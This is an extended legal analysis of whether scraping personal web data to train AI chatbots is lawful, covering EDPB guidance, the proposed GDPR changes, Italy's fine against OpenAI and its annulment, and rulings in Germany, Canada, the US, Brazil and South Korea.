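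The EDPB thinks that AI developers may be able to rely on the same reasoning, under four conditions:

- their activity resembles a search engine's in the relevant respects;
- they collect sensitive data only incidentally, as a residue that remains despite measures to prevent it;
- they can't readily tell whether, or how much, sensitive data they are collecting;
- they do what they can to prevent the data from spreading.

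To meet the last condition, developers have to filter before collection and delete sensitive data as soon as they find it. They also have to test the model against attacks that try to extract such data, filter its answers, and keep monitoring those answers after release.

Omnia fails the second condition. It took no measures, so its sensitive data aren't a residue, even if it never set out to collect any. Sift has a good chance, but it still has to show that a chatbot developer resembles a search engine operator. Both process huge numbers of pages without knowing what is on them. But a developer can't remove a fact from a trained model as easily as an operator can remove a link, so the comparison fails on removal, the most important part of the court's solution. The EDPB says that the ruling is not a general exemption. If a court refused to extend the ruling to AI training, careful developers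 would have no obvious defence for the sensitive data they collect despite their precautions.

### Correction, erasure and objection

People have the right to get wrong data about them corrected. They can ask a company to erase their data in several situations, such as when it processed the data unlawfully. If a company relies on legitimate interests to use their data, they can object for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

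Developers can honour these rights before training. If Nora Vell writes to Sift in time, it can delete her page from the dataset. The rights are much harder to honour after training because, as the EDPB concedes, developers can't easily delete personal data from a model with current techniques. For sensitive data, the EDPB asks developers to filter the model's answers for now and to consider removing the data from the model once reliable methods exist.

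Correction raises a similar problem. If a chatbot gives parents the wrong phone number for Nora Vell, there is no entry in the model to correct. The EDPB applies the duty of accuracy to a model's answers as well as its training data. It recommends that developers use reliable sources, record when they scraped each page, and check samples for errors. It also suggests checking the format of telephone numbers, presumably for developers who need them, since elsewhere it tells developers to filter those numbers out.

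Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft, praises the EDPB for admitting that a developer may not know what it has collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but complains that the EDPB doesn't always adjust its demands to these limits. This is a fair criticism of the rules on trained models, but it doesn't excuse developers from filtering data before training. If data are hard to remove afterward, developers have more reason to filter them first.

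### What happens to a model trained unlawfully?

Suppose a regulator finds that Omnia broke the law when it built its dataset. Under Opinion 28/2024, the consequences for the finished chatbot depend largely on whether the model itself still contains personal data.

The EDPB considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the training data about individuals, and very unlikely that ordinary queries would produce such data, whether or not the user wanted it. It rejects the view, favoured by some developers, that every model is anonymous because it consists of numbers. Regulators decide case by case, and must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They rely on evidence such as the developer's filters and its tests against known attacks.

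The 2023 attack on ChatGPT suggests that the model behind it would have failed this test. Luo and colleagues found low recovery rates in 2026, which would help a developer today argue that its model passes, though they tested other models.

The opinion then distinguishes three situations:

| Situation | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data and the same company uses it | may make the later use unlawful, depending on the case |
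| The model contains personal data and another company uses it | the second company should have checked how the first one built it |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | should not affect the later use |

In the third situation, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, provided that this involves no personal data. If Omnia scraped data unlawfully but made sure that no personal data remained in the model, the unlawful scraping alone would not make it illegal to sell the chatbot. Omnia would still be liable for the scraping. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a commentary on the opinion, lists the measures regulators can take, which include fines and the deletion of the dataset or even the model.

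EU data protection law treats the collection of data and the product built from it as separate questions. Amnesty's proposed ban would instead prohibit a product because of how its maker collected the data, regardless of what it contains.

### The proposal to change the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed adding provisions on AI training to the GDPR. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the two-part plan, published on 19 November 2025. The first part amends the AI Act, mainly by delaying its rules for high-risk systems, and doesn't change the legal grounds for using personal data. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval of this part in June, and it has been in force since July 2026. The second part would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation.

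The Commission proposed a new Article 88c that would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. It also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that incidentally end up in training datasets. The EU's data protection bodies said in February that they supported Article 88c if lawmakers added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position more than once. In April 2026 they opposed Article 88c, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported this as final. A later draft mentioned AI only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but doesn't itself create rules. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that by 6 October permission for AI training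 was back on course for adoption. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position that includes the article, renumbered 88bis.

Under the text, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies could process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, as Article 6 already defines them, so the weighing of interests would remain. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whichever legal ground a company used. Companies could hold sensitive data only as an incidental residue. They would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would put into law much of what the EDPB now derives from the search engine case, and would remove Sift's largest legal risk.

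The Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. But a new article would treat pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as non-personal when the company holding it can't identify the people it describes. This would benefit developers who buy pseudonymised datasets.

These changes are not law yet. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments tabled by members of the European Parliament. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it negotiate with the Council and the Commission. For now, companies have to comply with the existing GDPR.

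### Would the change legalise everything?

Supporters mainly want legal certainty. In September 2026, when the draft had only the recital, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) said that a recital would leave businesses unsure of their legal position and invite interpretations that differ between member states. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, had also recommended both Article 88c and the exception for sensitive data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Irish government, which chaired the Council's talks, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation. The argument about certainty has some force, since developers currently rely on a draft guideline, a case-by-case opinion and a ruling about search engines.

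The Austrian privacy group noyb says that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls the text a "digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies could use decades-old chats and posts, including those of people who were never their customers. It adds that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties, and that the large American companies would gain most because they hold the most data.

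noyb and Cornelißen can't both be right about the effect. If Article 88bis refers to legitimate interests as Article 6 defines them, a company would still have to show that it needed the data and that people's interests didn't outweigh its own. On that reading, the article mostly confirms the first step of the test, which neither Omnia nor Sift would fail today. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* came to a similar conclusion about the Commission's version, that it "clarifies, but it does not transform", while warning that the right to object is largely theoretical once a company has trained its model.

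noyb is right that the safeguards add little, and it has reason to worry about how regulators would apply the article. Once the law names AI development as a legitimate interest, a regulator may find it harder to rule against a developer in a close case. But that would tilt the test in the companies' favour rather than abolish it. Omnia would still have to explain why it needed the telephone numbers.

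noyb says that Germany supported the text, whereas Rudl reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Both could be partly right. According to Rudl, Germany objected to the provisions on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so it may have accepted the article on AI but rejected the package as a whole.

### Is such scraping simply unlawful?

The Good Lobby (2026), a European civil society group, praised Amnesty's report for calling scraping what it is "under EU law and most national laws: unlawful". This is wrong as a general statement about EU law. The group emphasises that companies lacked people's explicit consent, but the GDPR doesn't require consent if another ground applies. The EDPB's guidelines describe a kind of scraping that would generally pass the test, which would make little sense if all scraping for AI training were unlawful.

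The Good Lobby's examples don't establish the claim either. It cites Italy's case against OpenAI, but a court in Rome annulled the resulting fine in March 2026, before The Good Lobby wrote. Another example, a German ruling, concerns copyright. It also doesn't compare countries to support its claim about "most national laws."

Still, the claim is fairly close to the truth. Under the GDPR, a company has to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so Omnia loses if it can't show that it needed the data it took. Under the strict reading of Article 9, The Good Lobby would be right about almost every large scrape, and the only argument against that reading is a disputable comparison with search engines. Scraping personal data for AI training is unlawful in the EU unless the company can justify what it took and has protected the people concerned. OpenAI, Google and the others have published very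 little about their filters, which determine whether they are more like Omnia or more like Sift.

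## What have regulators and courts decided?

European data protection authorities have been investigating generative AI since early 2023, but none has made a lasting finding that a company broke the law by scraping the web for training data. Italy came closest when it fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026 without considering how OpenAI had trained its models. Canadian regulators went further, finding in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

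Amnesty International writes that data protection bodies "globally" have noted that these products may be unlawful. Its four examples all come from Europe, and only the Italian and Polish ones concern OpenAI's use of personal data. The German example is a copyright judgment, and the Dutch one is a study of chatbots' voting advice.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Italian case began on 20 March 2023, when a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The fault may also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details, and OpenAI wrote to 440 people in Italy about it. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there.

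The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, reports that the regulator's concerns already went well beyond the leak when it issued the emergency order. The Garante saw no legal basis for training on personal data, no proper notice to the people concerned, and no check on users' ages. On 11 April 2023 it agreed to lift the suspension if OpenAI met nine conditions.

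Several conditions would have helped someone like Nora Vell, the invented piano teacher, even if she had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it collected data for training and give people an online tool to object. It also had to let people correct false statements about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased. The conditions also required a media campaign to inform Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data. But none of the nine conditions required OpenAI to stop scraping or retrain its models.

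OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts the resulting privacy notice, opt-out and age check as real achievements, which the Garante obtained within weeks and without a fine. For the media campaign, OpenAI placed newspaper advertisements and an interview with its chief technology officer without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected strongly.

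The investigation also produced better evidence about ChatGPT's training data than anything in Amnesty's section on scraping. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, which it called the primary source for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also said it couldn't exclude all personal information in advance, because the models needed some to learn how language works and to answer questions.

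### The accusation that Amnesty cites

On 26 January 2024, the Garante formally accused OpenAI of violating the GDPR. Amnesty says the accusation was that OpenAI had done so "through its scraping", which is too simple. The Garante's charges were that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the March 2023 leak;
- failed to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
- told non-users nothing about the use of their data, and users too little;
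- failed to check users' ages;
- allowed ChatGPT to make false statements about people;
- not carried out the media campaign as ordered.

The second charge is the most closely related to scraping, but it concerns what OpenAI could prove about its preparation. The Garante did not rule out a legal basis for collecting public web pages.

Amnesty International also incorrectly writes that OpenAI relied on "a public interest exception to GDPR's requirement of consent". OpenAI repeatedly told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interests, as Chiara (2025) confirms in a law journal report on the case. Public interest is a separate ground, meant mainly for public bodies, so the mistake makes OpenAI's defence look much weaker than it was.

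### The fine

The Garante adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. The final list of violations covered the leak, the legal basis, the privacy notice, the age checks and the earlier campaign, but no longer included the charge about false statements. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*, and appealed.

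The dispute over the legal basis was largely about dates. OpenAI began its written assessment on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. It later produced a separate, undated assessment of its legitimate interests. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), the Garante didn't regard these documents as "decisive" because they didn't show that OpenAI had chosen a legal basis before the launch.

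OpenAI replied that it had no such duty at the time. It had trained GPT-3 in the United States, and it argued that the GDPR didn't apply until people in the EU started using ChatGPT as a service. If this defence is right, a company could scrape Nora Vell's page from outside the EU, train a model on it, and fall under EU law only when it offers the finished product to Europeans.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

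The outcome of the appeal depended on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. Under this rule, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one regulator, called its lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. For Google and Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national regulator can investigate what the company does to people in the regulator's own country.

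OpenAI was in this position when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the DPC recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante's formal accusation and more than eight months before the fine. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described the move as an apparent effort to reduce friction with regulators. The court made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

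The Garante argued that its powers depended on when the violations took place. It therefore kept the violations it considered finished before February 2024 and sent the continuing matters to Ireland. OpenAI argued that the Garante's powers depended on the date of the decision, and that the whole case should have gone to Ireland.

The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) agreed with OpenAI in its judgment of 18 March 2026. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its main EU establishment before the regulator reaches a final decision. The EDPB had written that the problem "mainly" concerned continuing violations. The Garante read this as a limit on the opinion's scope, but the judge read it as a remark about the most common situation.

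The judge also saw a practical problem with making jurisdiction depend on whether a violation was finished, because a court would have to examine the violation before it knew which regulator was allowed to examine it. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, including the reach of the GDPR, the legal basis for training and the size of the fine. The judge accepted the first, that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and didn't consider the other nine. Finding the Garante right about training wouldn't have changed the outcome, because a regulator can't impose a fine without jurisdiction.

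A ruling on the other grounds might not have settled the scraping question either. The judge could have found that OpenAI documented its legal basis too late without deciding whether legitimate interests can justify training on scraped data.

Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented OpenAI, announced a win in a "landmark" case without mentioning that the court had ruled only on jurisdiction. The court overturned the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had committed the alleged violations.

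### What Amnesty left out, and what has happened since

Amnesty's report mentions neither the fine, which had been public for 17 months when it was published, nor the annulment, which had been public for ten weeks. A footnote shows that the researchers consulted a news article about the January 2024 accusation on 21 May 2026, so they could have checked how the case had ended. Amnesty can't be blamed for missing the court's full reasoning, which became public on 28 May 2026, the day the report was published, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing.

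A reader of Amnesty's report would think that the accusation was still pending. The report omits that the Garante upheld most of its own charges after hearing OpenAI's defence, which would have been useful to Amnesty.

The Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, when PPC Land published *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) in early June. By mid-June, neither an appeal nor an Irish inquiry into ChatGPT's launch had been announced.

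Lawyers disagree about whether Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) could take over the case. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), says the DPC will presumably deal with the alleged violations and that the file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), are much more doubtful. They argue that the DPC gets its power from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which didn't exist when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If they are right, Italy has lost its power over the launch without any other country gaining it.

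The wording of the GDPR supports their doubt. It defines cross-border processing in terms of the activities of an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had no establishment there when it trained the first ChatGPT model. The judge quotes this definition but doesn't explain how it could cover OpenAI's earlier conduct. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide this.

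### Cologne lets Meta train on public posts

A German court considered whether AI training was lawful, although the case didn't involve scraping. Meta wanted to train its models on what adults in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that Meta improved its notices and objection form and added technical safeguards before resuming in May 2025.

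A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, because Meta had no equally effective alternative and the effect on users was limited. Meta had promised to remove details such as full names, email addresses and telephone numbers, and users could object or make their posts private before training began.

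The court also accepted that the posts would contain sensitive data about people other than those who wrote them. Drawing on EU case law about search engines, it held that the GDPR's prohibition on processing such data would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove them. The ruling is encouraging for AI developers because careful scrapers have to rely on the same comparison with search engines.

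But the court decided in urgent proceedings, after only a summary examination, and its ruling doesn't bind other courts. Meta could also notify its users through their accounts, whereas OpenAI has no account through which to warn Nora Vell that it is about to copy her website. The ruling is therefore weak support for scraping in general. It still counts against Amnesty's claim that bulk collection without consent is always disproportionate, because the court weighed the interests in such a case and allowed the training to go ahead.

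In August 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation because the matter wasn't urgent. It therefore didn't decide whether the training was lawful.

### Other European investigations

In 2023, regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations into ChatGPT. Poland's investigation followed a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, about whom ChatGPT had invented biographical details. Amnesty cites this investigation as current, but its source is a September 2023 news report. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, none of these authorities had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period as of March 2026. Shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of one regulator had said that its decision was ready and would be published imminently.

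In August 2024, Ireland's DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the social network X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok. It was the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X gave in, and the case ended that September without a ruling. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls the resulting halt permanent, while heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations* says X agreed to suspend the training "at least temporarily". Both descriptions make some sense, because X's permanent promise covered only posts it had processed between May and August 2024.

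Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a full inquiry in April 2025 into whether Grok's training used public posts lawfully and transparently. Its decision could become the most important European precedent on training with public data. The inquiry had not led to a fine by June 2026, when PPC Land counted the annulled Italian decision as the only final penalty against a major AI provider. That count leaves out smaller companies such as Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, which the Garante fined €5 million in 2025, mainly over its users' data and missing age checks. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry in February 2026, but it concerns sexualised images that people made with Grok, not training data.

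The DPC still seems to prefer negotiation. On 4 December 2026, it announced that large technology companies had promised not to train AI on private communications in Europe, such as emails and direct messages. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* notes that the DPC didn't name the companies. The promise doesn't cover personal information on public web pages.

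Like OpenAI before 2024, DeepSeek has no EU establishment and no lead authority. In January 2025, the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it had used for training and how it had informed people whose data it had scraped. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante then barred it from processing Italians' data, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. About a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in June 2026.

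Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to illustrate the possible effect of the Rome judgment. If the company opened an office in the EU and had it recognised before the final decision, even a month before one of these authorities imposed a fine, all of them would lose jurisdiction over the case.

### Clearview AI

European regulators have been much tougher on Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs from the web to build a facial recognition service. Its customers, mainly police forces, upload a picture of a face and receive matching photographs with links to their sources. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France later fined it another €5.2 million for not complying with the first decision.

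These cases help Amnesty by establishing that publishing a photograph doesn't give a company the right to collect it for whatever purpose it likes, and that a company with no office in the EU can still violate the GDPR. The regulators also rejected Clearview's reliance on legitimate interests, which shows that scraping public material can fail that test.

But the regulators objected mainly to Clearview's use of the photographs to identify people, which isn't the purpose of a language model. A regulator could apply the Clearview decisions fairly directly to a company that trained a model to name people from photographs. The decisions also support scrutiny of scraping for an ordinary chatbot, but they don't settle whether that scraping is lawful.

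Clearview's case also shows how hard it is to enforce such decisions abroad. The company denies that European regulators have authority over it. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine against it in 2023 on the grounds that its customers were foreign law enforcement bodies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

### The United States

American law starts from almost the opposite position to Amnesty's. About 20 states have general privacy laws, and these typically exempt publicly available information. California's exemption covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the public, or that has appeared in widely distributed media. Nora Vell's own web page would almost certainly qualify, so she couldn't use the law to stop a developer from copying it. A stolen passport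 scan posted online probably wouldn't qualify.

California has since clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it. That helps people whose data were already protected, but it doesn't remove the exemption for public information.

In early lawsuits over AI training, no court ruled on privacy or found that the scraping was lawful. Plaintiffs sued OpenAI in June 2023 over the scraping of personal data and withdrew the case that September. In a second case against OpenAI, a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in May 2024, criticising it for running to about 200 pages and including many irrelevant allegations. Plaintiffs in a similar case against Google dropped their privacy claims after a dismissal and continued with their copyright claims.

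Illinois is an exception for biometric data, because its law requires consent before a company collects measurements of someone's face. Clearview settled a case there in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. So American law can restrict scraping, but mostly where lawmakers have singled out a particular kind of data.

### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law generally requires consent. Its exception for public information covers only listed sources, such as telephone directories, public registers and publications to which the person supplied the information, so information visible on the web isn't automatically exempt.

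Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating ChatGPT in April 2023, and the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the following month. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the outset, PPC Land reports. This decision would have supported Amnesty's case far better than the Italian accusation. But it rests on a consent rule that the GDPR doesn't have, so a European regulator couldn't simply adopt its reasoning.

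Canada's rule is also under pressure from a May 2025 ruling on Alberta's similar privacy law, which Clearview had challenged. The judge held that the law's exception for public information was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, partly because the law would also restrict ordinary search engines. He widened the exception but left in place the finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for its scraping. Amnesty's proposed rule against bulk collection would also restrict search engines, a problem the judge addressed by considering the purpose of the scraping.

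### Brazil and South Korea

Brazil's data protection law allows companies to use information that people have clearly made public themselves, but companies must still respect those people's rights and the law's general principles. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on public posts, with a daily fine of 50,000 reais if it disobeyed. The authority objected to Meta's legal basis for using the data, how poorly it informed users, the obstacles to opting out, and the use of children's data.

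The regulator lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, offer a simpler way to object and exclude the data of under-18s. As in Ireland, the regulator used a suspension to obtain better conditions for training and then let it continue.

In March 2024, South Korea's privacy commission published the results of a review of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and two Korean companies. It found that web pages containing Koreans' identity numbers and similar details could end up in training data, and it recommended that the companies find them and remove them from the data. In July, the commission issued guidance that accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for training on publicly available data if developers take suitable precautions.

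The commission's recommendation is modest and doesn't make scraping unlawful. But it directly addresses the most harmful material, and a company can follow it before training, when removing the material is still fairly easy.

### Why copyright rulings don't settle the privacy question

Amnesty International also cites a November 2025 judgment of the Regional Court of Munich, and describes it accurately. GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this counted as copying under copyright law, and that OpenAI had infringed copyright again when ChatGPT displayed them. The judgment was not final when the court delivered it.

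Copyright protects the way an author has expressed something, while data protection law protects information about a person. Nora Vell's telephone number is personal data, but nobody holds copyright in it. Both laws protect the photograph on her website, and different people may hold the rights. If a friend took the picture, the friend normally owns the copyright, so an AI company could buy a licence from the friend and still need a legal basis to use Nora Vell's image.

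Permission to copy a work under copyright law does not by itself allow a developer to process the personal data in it. The EU's copyright directive lets developers copy works for automated analysis under certain conditions, but requires them to comply with data protection law when they do. In September 2024, a Hamburg court allowed LAION, the group behind LAION-5B, to copy a photographer's picture under an exception for scientific research. The ruling did not establish that LAION could process the data of the people shown in its billions of images.

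The Munich judgment is still useful evidence on one disputed fact, because the court found that the lyrics were in the models even though a model consists only of numbers. A privacy regulator could reason the same way about an address if it could show that the model had memorised it. GEMA lost the part of the case closest to privacy, its claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters.

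### The decisions compared

| Case | Body | Question decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT suspension, 2023 | Garante, Italy | Should OpenAI stop processing Italians' data during the investigation? | Suspended, then restored under nine conditions |
| ChatGPT fine, 2024 | Garante, Italy | Had OpenAI shown a legal basis, informed people and met other duties? | €15 million fine, later annulled |
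| OpenAI's appeal, 2026 | Court of Rome | Did Italy still have the power to impose the fine? | No; the court didn't examine the training |
| ChatGPT in Poland, since 2023 | Polish data protection authority | None yet | No published decision by March 2026 |
| Meta's public posts, 2025 | Higher Regional Court of Cologne | Should Meta's training be stopped urgently? | No; legitimate interests accepted after a summary examination |
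| Grok's training, 2024 | Irish High Court | None, because X agreed to stop | Permanent promise covering some posts |
| Grok's training, since 2025 | DPC, Ireland | None yet | No fine by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Garante, Italy | Should DeepSeek stop processing Italians' data? | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
| Clearview AI, 2022–2024 | Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands | May a company scrape faces to identify people? | No; fines of more than €90 million |
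| Suits against OpenAI and Google, 2023–2024 | Federal courts in California | None on whether training violates privacy | Privacy claims dismissed, withdrawn or dropped |
| ChatGPT in Canada, 2026 | Canadian privacy regulators | Did OpenAI have valid consent? | No |
| Meta in Brazil, 2024 | Brazilian data protection authority | Should Meta stop training on public posts? | Stopped, then allowed under conditions |
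| Review of AI companies, 2024 | South Korean privacy commission | Did they do enough to remove identity numbers from training data? | Recommended improvements |
| GEMA against OpenAI, 2025 | Regional Court of Munich | Did OpenAI infringe copyright in song lyrics? | Yes; not final when delivered |

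## How did the companies and others respond, and do the safeguards work?

Only two of the six companies that Amnesty accuses of unlawful scraping answered its letters before the report came out. OpenAI said it limits personal data in training, and Meta mostly sent links to its policies. The safeguards OpenAI has described make ChatGPT less likely to reveal someone's details, but do much less to stop the company from collecting those details. People who have never used ChatGPT depend mainly on what OpenAI removes before training without being asked.

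### Who answered

Amnesty International wrote to ten companies, but asked only six of them about scraping. Its report gives these dates, all in 2026:

| Company | Main subject | Letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | scraping | 1 April | 15 April |
| Meta | scraping | 1 April | 21 April |
| Google | scraping, environment | no date given | none |
| DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI | scraping | no date given | none |
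| Microsoft | environment | 8 May | 21 May |
| Amazon | environment | 8 May | replied, no date given |
| Intel | discrimination | 9 May | 22 May |
| VMware | discrimination | no date given | none |

The four AI developers that had not replied to Amnesty before publication do not appear to have responded publicly since. This leaves Amnesty's account of them uncontested, but it does not prove anything about their training data.

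Meta told Amnesty International that it was committed to the UN Guiding Principles but did not have time to respond in detail to each part of the analysis. It replied five weeks before publication, so it could have sent more later. The links it supplied included three years of human rights reports, several sites on transparency and safety, and the acceptable use policy for LLaMA. That policy covers how people may use the model, so it does not address the complaint about how Meta obtained the data.

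OpenAI's reply had a similar weakness. OpenAI cited its code of conduct for suppliers, its usage policies and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Only one passage that Amnesty quotes deals with training data. In it, OpenAI says it limits personal information in training, for example by excluding sources that "aggregate large amounts of personal data", and trains its models not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people.

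The other three replies have little to do with scraping. Microsoft said an independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI products over their full lifecycle. That would presumably include training data, but Amnesty doesn't report what the firm found. Intel said it may not control every use of its products. Amazon described its own human rights checks, and both Amazon and Microsoft answered questions about water and energy.

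Amnesty also wrote to OpenAI on 5 May about military uses of AI, as part of separate research. OpenAI (2026) replied on 12 May, referring to its April letter and setting out its limits on work for the US government, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance. It didn't discuss scraping further.

### Was Amnesty right to set OpenAI's answer aside?

Amnesty International writes that it has not verified OpenAI's claims and that they don't directly affect its findings. The lack of verification is reasonable because, as Amnesty reports it, OpenAI's reply had no list of excluded sources and no test results, so Amnesty had little to check.

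The second point is wrong by Amnesty's own standard. Amnesty says scraping should count as unlawful where a developer hides where its data came from and has no process for excluding personal data. OpenAI claimed to have such a process. That claim bears directly on whether the proposed ban would cover ChatGPT, so Amnesty needed to answer it. It could have argued that excluding a few types of website is far too little.

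Evidence for the argument had been public since 6 May, three weeks before Amnesty published. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises four Canadian regulators' findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. The regulators had powers and access that Amnesty lacked, and they interviewed OpenAI employees, read the results of the company's internal evaluations and tested ChatGPT in their own laboratory.

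The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. But they found that OpenAI's precautions were insufficient and that it had collected too much, including material from social media and discussion forums that could reveal people's health or political views. They also found that it hadn't been open enough about its sources. Someone who read its privacy notices might not have understood that OpenAI might train on a blog or forum post about them.

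These findings nearly satisfy both parts of Amnesty's test, at least for the older models, but they don't settle whether OpenAI's letter was accurate about its current models. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the full version of the findings, OpenAI described new measures that it had applied only to models after GPT-4. The regulators considered these measures but didn't test the later models, such as GPT-5.

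### OpenAI's defence in Canada

OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators a much fuller defence than it gave Amnesty. It had relied on legitimate interests in Italy, but Canadian law generally requires consent. OpenAI therefore argued that people had given implied consent, meaning their agreement could be inferred from the circumstances without anyone asking them.

The three regulators that ruled on this argument rejected it. They said a company generally needs express consent if the information is likely to be sensitive or if people wouldn't reasonably expect the use. They thought both conditions applied, because OpenAI had not removed enough sensitive material and hardly anyone at the time expected a company to train a language model on their posts. The point about expectations gets weaker every year as more people learn how chatbots work, but sensitive information would still generally require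 express consent, because a patient who knows about AI training hasn't necessarily agreed to it.

OpenAI also disputed the regulators' jurisdiction. It argued, much as in Italy, that before 30 November 2022 it had not offered ChatGPT in Canada and had no office or employees there. The regulators replied that OpenAI had a real and substantial connection to Canada, where it had several million monthly users by January 2024.

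OpenAI also said in its defence that it had trained its models to withhold private information even when anyone could find it with a search engine. This is a fair answer to the complaint that ChatGPT exposes people's private information, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed to collect that information.

### Telling crawlers to stay away

The oldest safeguard is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Nora Vell, the invented piano teacher, could add two lines to the file to ask OpenAI's crawler to stay off her whole site.

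The file is only a request. Well-behaved crawlers read it first and comply, but it cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. A website can also refuse to send pages to crawlers it recognises, though an operator can disguise a crawler as an ordinary visitor.

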